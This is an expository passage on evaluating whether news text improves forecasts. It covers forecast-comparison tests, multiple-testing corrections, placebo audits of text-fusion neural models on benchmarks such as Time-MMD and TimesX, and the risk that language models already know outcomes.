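A new text index should also beat older ones that are free to download. Barbaglia and colleagues compared their six tone scores with the news index of Shapiro and colleagues. The average of their six forecasts was significantly more accurate for all four targets. But averaging forecasts usually improves accuracy by itself, so the comparison doesn't show that their scoring method is better.

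### In-sample significance and Granger causality

Many studies first test whether text is significant in a regression fitted to the whole sample. A variable *Granger-causes* the target if its past values improve predictions that already use the target's own past. (Clive Granger proposed the definition in 1969. Despite the name, it concerns only prediction.) The usual test compares a regression with and without q lags of the text feature:

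F = [(S₀ − S₁) / q] / [S₁ / (n − k)]

Here S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared errors without and with text, n is the number of periods, and k is the number of coefficients in the larger regression. S₁ cannot exceed S₀, because setting the extra coefficients to zero turns the larger regression into the smaller one. The test therefore checks whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain.

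Adding text can make out-of-sample forecasts worse. Each useless coefficient estimated from n months raises the expected squared error by about 1/n of the error variance, so three useless coefficients estimated from 60 months of training data raise it by about 5 percent. Estimating the coefficient of a useful text feature adds the same kind of error, so the feature improves the forecast only if it reduces the error by more than that.

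Barbaglia and colleagues found that tone about the financial sector and tone about the economy each significantly predicted US GDP two to four quarters ahead when they used all their data. In their test forecasts, neither score significantly improved on the baseline (p = 0.92 and 0.65). The two tests aren't identical, since the second combined all horizons, including nowcasts in which the scores had not looked useful. But *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* reports a similar result for Britain. Tone about the financial sector significantly predicted GDP in sample, yet none of the six tone scores significantly improved forecasts made more than 165 days before the release.

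The advantage of in-sample tests is that they use all the data. An out-of-sample test on 13 years of quarterly GDP has only 52 outcomes and can easily miss a small but real effect. A significant in-sample result is a good reason to test a feature further, but it doesn't measure how much a forecaster would have gained.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what became the standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts. Let e₁ₜ be the baseline's error in month t and e₂ₜ the text model's error. With squared errors, the difference in loss is

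dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

which is positive in months when the text model did better. The test statistic divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / (ω̂ / √n)

where n is the number of forecasts and ω̂ measures how much the monthly differences vary. Without autocorrelation, ω̂ is simply their standard deviation. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a value beyond ±1.96, and a one-sided test for improvement requires more than 1.645.

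Suppose a forecaster tests a tone score over 60 months. The baseline has a mean squared error of 1.00 and the text model 0.94, so d̄ = 0.06 and the RMSE falls by 3 percent. If the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 0.40 and no autocorrelation, then

DM = 0.06 / (0.40 / √60) = 1.16

A gain this large could easily be due to chance. With the same average gain and the same variation, the forecaster would need about (1.96 × 0.40 / 0.06)² = 171 test months, more than 14 years, for the test statistic to reach 1.96. Many text archives are too short to provide that many test months and an earlier training period.

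Forecasts several months ahead need a further adjustment because their errors overlap. A surprise in May affects both the six-month forecast made in January and the one made in February. For forecasts h periods ahead, the usual formula is

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁)

where γ̂₀ is the variance of dₜ and γ̂ⱼ is its covariance with its own value j periods earlier. If dₜ had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous month's value and none with earlier values, the statistic in the example would fall from 1.16 to 0.92.

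In small samples, this formula can give a negative variance, which makes the statistic impossible to compute. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happened in about 20 percent of simulations with 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, and in more than 40 percent with eight forecasts. They recommend a version of the statistic by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone that uses a different variance estimate. The problem affects published work, since several studies they cite used fewer than 25 forecasts at such horizons.

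Data revisions also complicate testing, because a model fitted to revised figures may have to forecast a first estimate. *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) derives tests that account for revisions.

### The Clark-West test

The Diebold-Mariano test is hard to pass when the text model is the baseline plus extra terms. The baseline is then *nested* in the text model, meaning that the two are identical if the text coefficients are zero. If the text is useless, the larger model should forecast worse, because it estimates coefficients whose true value is zero, and the errors in those estimates enter the forecast. Equal accuracy is therefore mild evidence in favor of the text.

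Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the text model's error. Their test uses

fₜ = e₁ₜ² − [e₂ₜ² − (ŷ₁ₜ − ŷ₂ₜ)²]

where ŷ₁ₜ and ŷ₂ₜ are the forecasts without and with text. For forecasts one period ahead, the statistic is the average of fₜ divided by its ordinary standard error. They use a one-sided test, with a critical value of 1.282 at the 10 percent level and 1.645 at the 5 percent level.

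In the 60-month example, suppose that the forecasts differ by 0.05 in mean square. The average of fₜ is then 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. If fₜ also has a standard deviation of 0.40, the statistic is

CW = 0.11 / (0.40 / √60) = 2.13

This is significant at the 5 percent level, although the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the same forecasts was only 1.16.

Both results can be right because the tests compare the text model's error with different benchmarks. If the tone score were useless, the model's expected error would have been about 1.05. Its actual error was 0.94, a difference too large to attribute to luck under the Clark-West test, so the score probably contains information about the target. The Diebold-Mariano test compares 0.94 with 1.00, the error without text, and that difference is too small to be sure of. The score may be informative even though the available data are too short to estimate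 its coefficient well enough to be useful.

The adjustment treats the whole difference between the two forecasts as noise, including the part that reflects real information, so the 0.11 does not estimate how much accuracy the text could add. A text model can pass the Clark-West test while forecasting worse than the baseline. If its mean squared error were 1.01 against the baseline's 1.00, and the squared difference between the forecasts averaged 0.10, the average of fₜ would be 0.09 and the statistic 1.74.

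Clark and West simulated 48 settings in which the extra predictors were useless, using a test that should have given a false positive 10 percent of the time. The typical rate was about 8 percent with the adjustment but below 1 percent without it, so the unadjusted test would also miss many useful predictors. Researchers should therefore use the adjusted test to find out whether news contains any additional information, but a forecaster deciding whether to replace an existing model should give more weight to the unadjusted comparison.

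Two models can overlap without one containing the other, as when one uses jobs data and news and the other uses jobs data and a survey. If only the jobs data help predict the outcome, the two forecasts become nearly identical, and the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic both approach zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a small random disturbance to both, so researchers don't have to check for overlap first.

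### Forecast encompassing

A text forecast can be less accurate than the baseline and still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Consider the combination

ŷ = (1 − δ) ŷ₁ + δ ŷ₂

The weight on the text forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is

δ = [E(e₁²) − E(e₁e₂)] / [E(e₁²) + E(e₂²) − 2E(e₁e₂)]

where E means the expected value. If δ = 0, the baseline *encompasses* the text forecast, meaning that mixing in the text forecast can't improve it.

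Suppose a survey of economists has a mean squared error of 1.00, a forecast made from news alone has 1.20, and the average product of their errors is 0.80. Then the weight on the news forecast is δ = 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. Combining the two forecasts with this weight lowers the mean squared error to 0.93, even though the news forecast alone is less accurate than the survey.

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, found that the usual regression test of whether δ is zero becomes unreliable when errors aren't normally distributed, which is a concern in data with crises. Their alternative applies the Diebold-Mariano formula to dₜ = e₁ₜ(e₁ₜ − e₂ₜ). The test is one-sided because a negative weight would make little sense. When the baseline is nested in the text model, the average of fₜ in the Clark-West test is twice the average of dₜ, so the two tests are equivalent.

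| Test | Monthly quantity | What a significant result means |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano | e₁² − e₂² | The text model's forecasts were more accurate than the baseline's |
| Clark-West | e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²] | The text contains predictive information that the baseline lacks |
| Encompassing | e₁(e₁ − e₂) | Giving the text forecast some weight would improve the baseline |

None of these tests shows that the words, rather than some other difference between the models, produced the gain. Researchers can check this with placebo text.

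### When researchers try many text features

At the 5 percent level, a useless text index has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a test by luck. If a researcher tries 20 independent useless indices, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Reporting only the best one makes a result that luck would probably produce look like evidence that the text improved the forecast.

Halbert White's *Reality Check*, published in 2000, tests the best model while accounting for the search that found it. It works as follows:

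1. For each text model k, compute the average loss difference d̄ₖ from the baseline. The test statistic is the largest value of √n × d̄ₖ.
2. Build an artificial sample by drawing blocks of consecutive months at random from the test period, with replacement. Use the same months for every model.
3. For each model, subtract the original d̄ₖ from its average in the artificial sample, which removes any real advantage. Multiply by √n and record the largest result.
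4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as large as the original statistic.

Using the same months for every model preserves the similarities between them, so testing 20 nearly identical word lists raises the threshold for significance much less than testing 20 unrelated indices. With 20 independent indices whose loss differences have equal variance, the best would need a statistic of about 2.80 instead of 1.645. The Clark-West value of 2.13 looked convincing for a single tone score, but the best of 20 independent scores with no predictive value would reach it about 28 percent of the time.

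Adding very poor models to the Reality Check can make it harder for a good one to pass. The test treats every model as if it were exactly as good as the baseline, so an erratic model with large errors can produce large gains by luck in the artificial samples. Peter Hansen's 2005 *test for superior predictive ability* divides each model's average by its standard error, so that erratic models no longer dominate, and stops treating clearly inferior models as equal to the baseline. With 60 months of data, a model counts as clearly inferior if this ratio is below about −1.68.

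The *model confidence set*, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, doesn't require a baseline. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. At a 90 percent confidence level, the remaining set contains the best model with a probability of at least 90 percent in large samples. If the set contains both the baseline and several text models, there isn't enough evidence that any of them is more accurate than the others. This result is common with short samples.

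Some researchers instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant. The simplest method ranks S p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the jth by S/j. With 25 horizons, a single p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.25, but if the ten smallest are all 0.01, the tenth becomes 0.025. A p-value that is significant when many horizons have similarly small ones may therefore not be significant on its own.

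Barbaglia and colleagues used a version of this method for their in-sample tests. For their out-of-sample tests, they used one by Rogier Quaedvlieg that averages the loss differences over all horizons, so they couldn't pick the best horizon. Neither method corrects for testing six tone scores on four targets. Of the 24 out-of-sample combinations, five were significant at the 10 percent level. If every score were useless and had a 10 percent chance of passing, two or three would be expected by chance. Useless scores probably pass less often than that, since they tend to make forecasts worse, so some of the five are likely to be real, but the results don't show which.

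Kabiri and colleagues tested whether professional forecasters had missed information in the news index. They ran 20 tests, one for each combination of target and horizon. Five had p-values below 0.10, compared with two expected by chance. None of the five concerned industrial production.

All these corrections account only for the attempts that researchers report. If researchers abandoned ten word lists before writing the paper, the Reality Check can't correct for those lists. Choosing features inside each training window is safer because it produces a single sequence of forecasts to test, although researchers could still try several selection methods and report only the best.

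### Gains confined to one crisis

In the 60-month example, the total reduction in squared error is 60 × 0.06 = 3.6. Six months of a financial crisis with a reduction of 0.6 each would account for all of it.

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's *fluctuation test*, published in 2010, looks for such periods. It computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic over a moving window of m months:

Fₜ = (sum of dⱼ over the window) / (ω̂ √m)

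A 12-month window containing the whole crisis would have a value of 3.6 / (0.40 × √12) = 2.6. This would be significant if the researcher had chosen the window in advance. The fluctuation test requires a value close to 3 for a window this short because it examines many windows, one of which is likely to look good by chance.

Barbaglia and colleagues applied this test to the United States with windows of about two years. News improved the forecasts mainly around 2004, in the 2008–2009 recession, and in 2015 and 2016, and usually only one or a few of the six tone scores helped at a time. In *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, the gains for Spain, Italy and France came largely during recessions. The study's test period runs to 2019 and starts in 2007 so that it includes both recessions between 2008 and 2013. Its average gains are therefore probably larger than a forecaster would get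 in a more typical 13 years.

A gain that appears only in crises can still be valuable, because forecasts tend to be most wrong then. But one crisis provides little evidence about the next. The tone of text about banks might have been an excellent predictor in 2008 and useless in a recession caused by a pandemic. The European study, however, reports that its sentiment-based forecasts picked up the collapse of spring 2020 and the rebound that followed, which is some evidence that the benefit isn't limited to financial crises.

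A forecaster would also like to know in advance when to rely on the text. Giacomini and White proposed a test for this in 2006. In its simplest form, it is the regression

dₜ₊ₕ = a + b zₜ + uₜ₊ₕ

where zₜ is something known when the forecast is made, such as stock market volatility. If b is positive, the text model's advantage grows with volatility, and the forecaster can switch to it when volatility is high.

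### Forecasts of ranges and probabilities

News may say little about the most likely outcome but a lot about the risk of a very bad one. Squared error can miss this, so researchers also score forecasts of a *quantile*, such as the level that output growth has only a 10 percent chance of falling below. For a quantile τ, the usual score is

loss = e × (τ − I)

where e is the outcome minus the forecast quantile, and I is 1 if the outcome falls below that quantile and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 10 percent quantile is −0.5. If growth is +0.5, the loss is 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10. If growth is −1.0, it is −0.5 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.45. The score penalizes an unexpected fall more heavily per point, but it also penalizes a forecaster who always predicts disaster.

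Barbaglia and colleagues found that the average of the six text forecasts significantly improved forecasts of the 10 percent quantile for industrial production, employment and consumer prices, but not for GDP. The tone of manufacturing news improved the employment forecast at that quantile (p = 0.03) but not at the median (p = 0.85).

They also scored the forecasts by whether outcomes fell below the predicted 10 percent quantile, using the loss (τ − I)², where τ is 0.1 and I is 1 if the outcome fell below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Tone about the financial sector significantly improved the industrial production forecasts by this measure, but not by the usual quantile score. The improvement deserves less weight than the quantile score result because the loss is 0.81 when an outcome falls below the quantile and 0.01 when it doesn't, so a model can get a nearly perfect score by setting the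 quantile far too low.

To evaluate a full probability distribution, researchers often use the *continuous ranked probability score*:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − I(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, and I(y ≤ z) is 1 if y was at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and forecasts that are both narrow and correct score best. For yes-or-no events, such as whether a recession starts, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a recession starts, a forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 and a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81. Any of these losses can replace squared error in the Diebold-Mariano test.

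### Measuring gains by costs and decisions

A forecast error in one direction usually costs more than an error in the other. A parts supplier might lose $5 for every part it is short and $1 for every part left over. It should stock enough to meet demand with a probability of 5/6, so it needs a good forecast of the 83rd percentile of demand. A text model that improves the forecast of average demand but not of that percentile doesn't help the supplier decide how much to stock.

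Other decisions depend on whether a probability crosses a threshold. Suppose a factory can pay $10,000 for a backup supplier and avoid a $50,000 loss if its usual supplier fails. It should pay whenever the probability of failure exceeds 20 percent. If news raises the estimate from 5 to 12 percent, the forecast may be more accurate, but the factory still wouldn't pay for the backup. A smaller change, from 18 to 22 percent, would alter the decision.

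The forecaster can therefore replay each decision over the test period and add up the costs with and without text. For stock forecasts, the comparison is of profit after trading costs. Suppose that over 60 months the text leads the factory to prepare for two failures it would otherwise have missed, saving $80,000, and causes one false alarm that costs $10,000. The net saving is $70,000. If the news archive costs $20,000 a year, the factory would spend $100,000 on it over those five years, $30,000 more than it saved. The estimated saving is also very uncertain, because the decisions differed in only three of the 60 months.

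## Neural models that read text, and whether they use its content

Neural networks can take in whole articles, so a forecaster doesn't have to reduce them to a tone score first. But a text's influence is spread over thousands or millions of weights, which are hard to interpret, whereas a regression has one coefficient per text feature. Adding a text input may improve a network's forecasts even if they don't depend on the words. The main way to check is to replace the real text with placebo text and see whether the improvement remains.

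### How the designs combine numbers and text

Most of these models have a *backbone*, the network that forecasts from numbers, and a *text encoder*, a language model that turns each text into an embedding. Developers often freeze the encoder, keeping its weights fixed during training.

*Early fusion* joins the two before the backbone. A small layer ψ shrinks each date's embedding e to a few numbers, which become extra columns beside the target's history x:

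ŷ = f(x, ψ(e))

Here f is the backbone. TaTS, a model that uses GPT-2 as its encoder, works this way. So does the model in Liang, Gu and colleagues (2026), *TAC-Time*, which also splits every column, including those made from text, into a slow trend and faster seasonal movements. (Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TiMi*, use "early fusion" for a different design, which translates the numbers into a language model's own vectors.)

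*Late fusion* computes a separate contribution from the text and blends it with the backbone's forecast:

ŷ = (1 − w) f(x) + w g(e)

MM-TSFlib, the software library that accompanies the Time-MMD benchmark, uses late fusion, combining the outputs of the backbone and the text part in a weighted average. If the backbone forecasts 10, the text part gives 14 and the text part's weight w is 0.1, the result is 10.4.

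*Cross-attention* uses one input to decide how much weight each piece of the other gets. In the version that Su, Tian and colleagues (2025) use in *Text Reinforcement for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting*, the backbone divides the history into short stretches and computes two vectors for each, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The text supplies a query q. In its basic form, the calculation is

z = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

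and d is the length of the vectors. If q·kᵢ/√d is 2, 1 and 0 for three stretches, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An article comparing this winter with the last one could therefore shift the weight toward last winter's values. A final layer turns z into a forecast.

*Prompting* uses a language model without a backbone. The forecaster writes the past values and the text into a prompt and asks the model for the next values. This needs no training, but language models tend to be less precise with numbers than dedicated forecasting models.

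### Why switching off the text is a weak control

Developers usually measure the value of text by comparing the full model with the same model with its text branch switched off. Suppose the backbone's forecasts are 0.3 too low on average, and the text branch has learned to add 0.3 regardless of the text. Switching off the branch makes the forecasts worse, so the developer credits the text, even though blank input would have produced the same gain. Switching off the branch may also remove other inputs.

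A placebo test replaces the text a model receives while keeping the model and its numerical inputs the same. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used five substitutes for the original text.

| Condition | Text given to the model | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | Whether having any text matters |
| Constant | "Time series data point." on every date | Whether the model needs text with real content |
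| Shuffled | Real text from another date in the same dataset | Whether the text has to match the date |
| Cross-domain | Real text about another subject, from the same date or the latest earlier one | Whether the subject matters |
| Oracle | The future values, written out | Whether the model can read numbers in text |

If a model benefits from the text's content, the first four should raise its error. The oracle should lower it, provided the encoder can represent numbers.

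Researchers can replace the real text with placebo text only at test time, or they can also retrain the model on the placebo text. Replacing it only at test time shows whether a trained model's forecasts depend on the words. Retraining better measures how much the words improve the forecasts, because unfamiliar text can make a trained model less accurate even if the real text never helped it.

### The audit of three models on Time-MMD

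In an audit published in August 2026, Sridhar and colleagues used Time-MMD, whose nine datasets include the monthly US retail price of chicken, weekly gasoline prices and the weekly share of patients with flu-like illness. The text in these datasets comes from official reports and web searches.

They tested TaTS, MM-TSFlib and Aurora, a pretrained forecasting model that brings in text through cross-attention. They retrained TaTS and MM-TSFlib on each kind of text with eight backbones, four horizons and three random seeds, for a total of 864 runs per model and condition. Aurora needs no retraining and has one backbone, so it took 108 runs per condition. The table gives the change in mean squared error relative to the error with the original text.

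| Condition | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| Constant | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| Shuffled | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| Cross-domain | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| Oracle | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text branch off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.55% |

All the substitutions changed the average error by less than 0.5 percent, and the largest change was 0.16 percent. Yet switching off the text branch raised the error of MM-TSFlib and TaTS, as their developers had reported. (For TaTS, the rise is equivalent to about 3.7 percent in RMSE.)

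Sridhar and colleagues attribute the difference to a numerical column in Time-MMD called prior_history_avg. A language model produced the column by forecasting the target from its own past, and the result is close to a moving average. Calling it p, the forecasts are

TaTS: ŷ = 0.5 f(x, ψ(e)) + 0.5 p

MM-TSFlib: ŷ = 0.9 f(x) + 0.1 [g(e) + p]

The setting that turns off the text also sets the second term's weight to zero, which removes the column, so comparing the two settings measures the combined effect of the text and the column. TaTS's developers could easily have missed this, because the blending with p appears in their released code but not in their paper's equations.

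The evidence that the gain comes from the column is strongest for MM-TSFlib. Setting the column to zero while keeping the text raised its error by 1.5 percent, most of the 1.9 percent rise from switching off both. The same test doesn't work for TaTS, because replacing half of the forecast with zero distorts its scale. If the backbone and the column both give 10, for example, the forecast drops to 5. The resulting 20 percent rise in error is therefore a poor measure of the column's value. The evidence for TaTS is indirect. Changing the words had no effect, so the gain must come from something else that is lost when both are switched off. The audit's ten conditions didn't include a run with the text off and the column on, which would have measured the column's contribution directly.

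### How far the audit's result can be trusted

The averages could hide effects in individual datasets. Errors on the Security dataset, which records disaster and emergency grants, are so large that they account for about 94 percent of Aurora's average. Elsewhere, removing the text from MM-TSFlib changed the error by −5 to +11 percent, depending on the dataset and backbone. When all 72 combinations are weighted equally, removing the text raised the error by only about 0.2 percent, and in four of the nine datasets the average error fell. The trade-balance dataset showed the largest average benefit from text, 2.4 percent, but half of its backbones did about as well or better without text.

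The TaTS result is suspicious because, for most backbones and datasets, the change was 0.00 percent with every substitute. A network retrained on different inputs would normally give at least slightly different results. Sridhar and colleagues had already found and fixed a fault in the released code that kept the layer ψ at its random starting values. Another fault may still keep the text from reaching the forecast, in which case the result would reflect the code more than early fusion itself.

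Aurora's error was identical with its text branch on and off in all nine datasets. But empty text lowered its error on the trade-balance data by 3.5 percent and constant text raised it by 4.7 percent, so turning the branch off should have changed the error too. Aurora's released code has no option for turning off the text, so Sridhar and colleagues added one, which may not have worked in these runs. Either way, their audit didn't reproduce the gain from text that Aurora's developers had reported, so they can't explain where that gain came from.

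In a separate check, Aurora's attention weights over its ten text vectors were nearly uniform for every kind of text, scoring about 0.975 on a scale where 1 means completely uniform. Forecasts made with and without text had an average squared difference of 0.041. Sridhar and colleagues call this negligible beside an average squared error of about 8.6, but the Security dataset inflates that error, which averages about 0.5 across the other eight datasets. Some of the difference between the forecasts is probably noise, since Aurora generates them by random sampling.

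The audit covers one benchmark and three models with frozen encoders, BERT or GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019. These encoders produce almost identical embeddings for texts from consecutive dates in Time-MMD, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for BERT and 0.99 for GPT-2. They also split numbers into tokens that don't preserve magnitude, so the oracle was a weak test. A sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected" would have been a better test. Models can use text under other conditions. Xu and colleagues found that random or empty text made their weather-based forecasts worse.

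### Why training can leave the text unused

*Does Text Actually Help?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to reach a similar conclusion about MM-TSFlib and TaTS two months before the audit. It measured the *effective rank* of the text branch's output, which is low when different texts produce nearly the same vector. The rank was low for both models with all six backbones tested, a result the paper calls *text collapse*.

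Their explanation is that recent values usually predict the next ones well, so training can reduce the error fastest by adjusting the numerical branch. Once that branch has learned what it can, the remaining error does little to train the text branch to distinguish one report from another.

They propose giving the text a task that the numbers can't do. Their model, REST-TS, first makes a forecast from numbers alone and computes what it missed:

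R = y − ŷ(numbers only)

It then splits R into a smooth trend, rapid fluctuations that it treats as noise, and a remainder that should contain sudden events. The text branch is trained to predict the trend and the events. If a numerical model forecasts gasoline at $3.00 and the actual price is $3.40, the text branch learns from the $0.40 error rather than the whole price.

Nguyen and colleagues report lower errors and a higher effective rank than MM-TSFlib and TaTS. A higher rank shows that the output varies with the text, but only a placebo test can show whether this improves the forecast. The text branch could also learn to match accidental patterns in R, a real danger when datasets cover a few hundred months.

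### When text helped on 14 datasets

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, compared models with and without text on 14 datasets, eight of them from Time-MMD. A number-only model had the lowest squared error on six datasets and the lowest absolute error on seven, even though only three models were number-only and ten used text.

Comparing the same model with and without text is a more direct test. Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model, had an average squared error of 0.466 without text and 0.471 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Prompted language models did much worse, with the best averaging 0.749, although prompting won on two datasets. These language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5, all date from 2024 or earlier.

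Text tended to help more when the numerical model was weak and when there was more training data. A larger language model helped when it was prompted, but made little difference when it served only as an encoder. The stage at which text was fused with the numerical data also mattered. On five datasets, Chronos had an average squared error of 0.412 without text, 0.413 with early fusion, 0.390 with fusion in the middle of the network and 0.364 with late fusion. Results varied a lot around these averages, and late fusion was not best on every dataset.

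In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues used artificial series in which they controlled what the text added. In one version, the trend changed direction exactly where the forecast began, so only the text indicated the new direction. In the other, the trend changed earlier, so the numbers given to the model already showed the new trend. They repeated the comparison with changes in seasonal patterns and with spikes. The table gives mean squared errors.

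| What changed | Only the text reveals it: without text | With text | The numbers also show it: without text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.811 | 0.477 | 0.449 | 0.428 |
| Seasonal pattern | 0.299 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Spikes | 3.851 | 3.267 | 5.798 | 5.714 |

The same words can therefore be very useful or nearly worthless, depending on how much of their information is already in the numerical data. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on real series, using texts they wrote to describe the future with varying precision. Errors increased as the descriptions became vaguer, and were highest when the text described only past values. This may be part of the problem with Time-MMD, since much of the text in official reports describes what has already happened.

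### TimesX and the value of dates

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, published in July 2026, introduces TimesX, a benchmark of 190 series made up of weekly Google search volumes and daily commodity prices and exchange rates. Each series comes with a general description, dates and holidays, summaries of related series, and recent events. The main results cover only forecasts starting in July 2024 or later, after the language models' knowledge cutoffs.

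The table gives each method's absolute error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from the previous season.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 (numbers only) | 0.645 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash with text | 0.650 |
| GPT-4o with text | 0.643 |
| Average of TimesFM-2.5 and Gemini | 0.619 |
| Average of TimesFM-2.5 and GPT-4o | 0.627 |
| Average of TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 (numbers only) | 0.668 |
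| Gemini writes code to revise TimesFM-2.5's forecast | 0.713 |

Averaging Gemini's forecasts with those of TimesFM-2.5, the best numerical model, reduced the error by 4 percent compared with TimesFM-2.5 alone. Some of this gain would probably occur without text, since averaging forecasts usually helps. Averaging TimesFM-2.5 with a Gemini forecast made from the numbers and dates alone would test this better than the average with Moirai-2.0, which isn't a good control because Moirai-2.0 is much less accurate than Gemini (0.722 on its own).

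Most of Gemini's gain from context came from dates and holidays. With only a general description of the series, its error was 0.787. Adding dates and holidays lowered it to 0.670, about 85 percent of the total improvement. Adding either events or related series as well raised the error slightly, to 0.674, but adding both lowered it to 0.650. A plausible reason is that events describe what happened, while related series help in estimating the size of the effect. News of a cut in oil production, for example, is easier to use in a gasoline forecast alongside the recent price of crude. The result for dates and holidays is less encouraging for text, because a numerical model can take holidays as a column of zeros and ones.

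Even the small gain from events may be overstated. The software that collects events first looks for peaks and unexpected movements in a series, then finds events that match them. The prompt includes only events announced before the forecast begins, but the software works in three-month blocks. If it picked an August announcement because search volume jumped in September, a September forecast would benefit from hindsight about which announcements mattered.

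The benchmark's results also depend on the test period. In the 120 search series, the errors of Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose by about 13 percent after their knowledge cutoff, while those of two numerical models rose by less than 2 percent. Gemini had a lower error than TimesFM-2.5 before the cutoff (0.514 versus 0.563) but a higher one afterward (0.594 versus 0.573), so testing only on the earlier period would have favored the model that did worse later.

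These language models came out in 2024 or early 2025. A smaller test included GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which use longer reasoning, and found no clear advantage for them. All of these models had successors by late 2026, so the rankings may no longer hold.

### Texts written to matter

Context is Key, a 2024 benchmark, gives a much more favorable picture of language models. Its texts were written by hand to contain information essential to the forecast. For example, a text might state that a shop will be closed on Thursday, which implies that Thursday's sales will be zero.

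TimesX compares the same three methods on Context is Key and on its own benchmark. On Context is Key, Gemini with text was far more accurate than TimesFM-2.5, and Gemini writing code to revise TimesFM-2.5's forecast did better still. On the TimesX benchmark, the order was reversed. Code is a good way to set Thursday's sales to zero, but it is less useful when an article says that producers have extended a supply agreement and the model must infer the effect on prices. Context is Key measures whether a model can follow relevant information it is given, but a forecaster with a news archive also has to find that information and estimate its effect.

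Text quality still matters with real series. When TimesX replaced the text in Time-MMD with events from its own software, keeping Gemini and the numbers the same, the error fell from 0.906 to 0.840. The audit's null result may therefore be partly due to Time-MMD's text as well as the models that read it, though the new text carries the same risk of hindsight.

### New designs from 2026

TiMi, a model by Lin and colleagues, contains several small networks, called *experts*, and uses the text's embedding to choose which of them process the series. Another set of experts depends only on the numbers. Adding both sets to PatchTST, a numerical model, reduced its squared error by an average of 18 percent on six Time-MMD datasets. The next table shows the text's effect separately for the five datasets with a full breakdown.

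| Dataset | PatchTST | TiMi without its text experts | Full TiMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken prices | 0.242 | 0.204 | 0.193 |
| Gasoline prices | 0.288 | 0.231 | 0.229 |
| Flu-like illness | 1.252 | 1.267 | 1.194 |
| Unemployment | 1.293 | 0.988 | 0.886 |
| Traffic | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

In four of the five, most of the improvement remained without the text experts. Flu is the exception, and weekly flu reports could plausibly contain information that the case numbers don't. Lin and colleagues also replaced the trained language model with one that had random weights, and TiMi then did worse than with no text experts. This suggests that the language model's training matters, but the text stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether TiMi needs the report for the right week. Shuffling the reports across weeks would test that.

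*TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCo, which combines prompting with a numerical model. A small language model reads the numbers and the text and makes several forecasts. The median and spread of these forecasts become two extra input columns for Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, so that it can learn to rely less on the language model when its forecasts vary more.

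Ram and colleagues tested CoCo on 30 datasets in November 2026. Its average absolute error was 0.719, just under 3 percent lower than the 0.738 for Chronos-2 fine-tuned on the same series without text. The gain varied with the source of the text. With 64 to 256 past values as input, CoCo's error was about 4 percent lower on series paired with dated news articles and 3 percent lower on stock prices paired with financial news. It was no lower on Time-MMD, which fits the audit, although CoCo improved by 4 percent there under the benchmark's original settings.

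CoCo did worse than Chronos-2 when the text was misleading, that is, when the language model itself forecast better without it. The spread of the language model's forecasts didn't prevent this. When the forecasts agreed closely but the text was unhelpful, Chronos-2 relied on them and its errors increased. Ram and colleagues suggest judging the text's reliability by how well it has matched the series in the past.

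## Language models that may already know the outcome

A language model can pass every placebo test and still have an unfair advantage when tested on past data. If its training text describes what happened after an article appeared, the real article may produce better forecasts than shuffled text because it identifies an event whose outcome the model learned in training. Dating the article correctly doesn't prevent this, because the later information is already in the model's weights.

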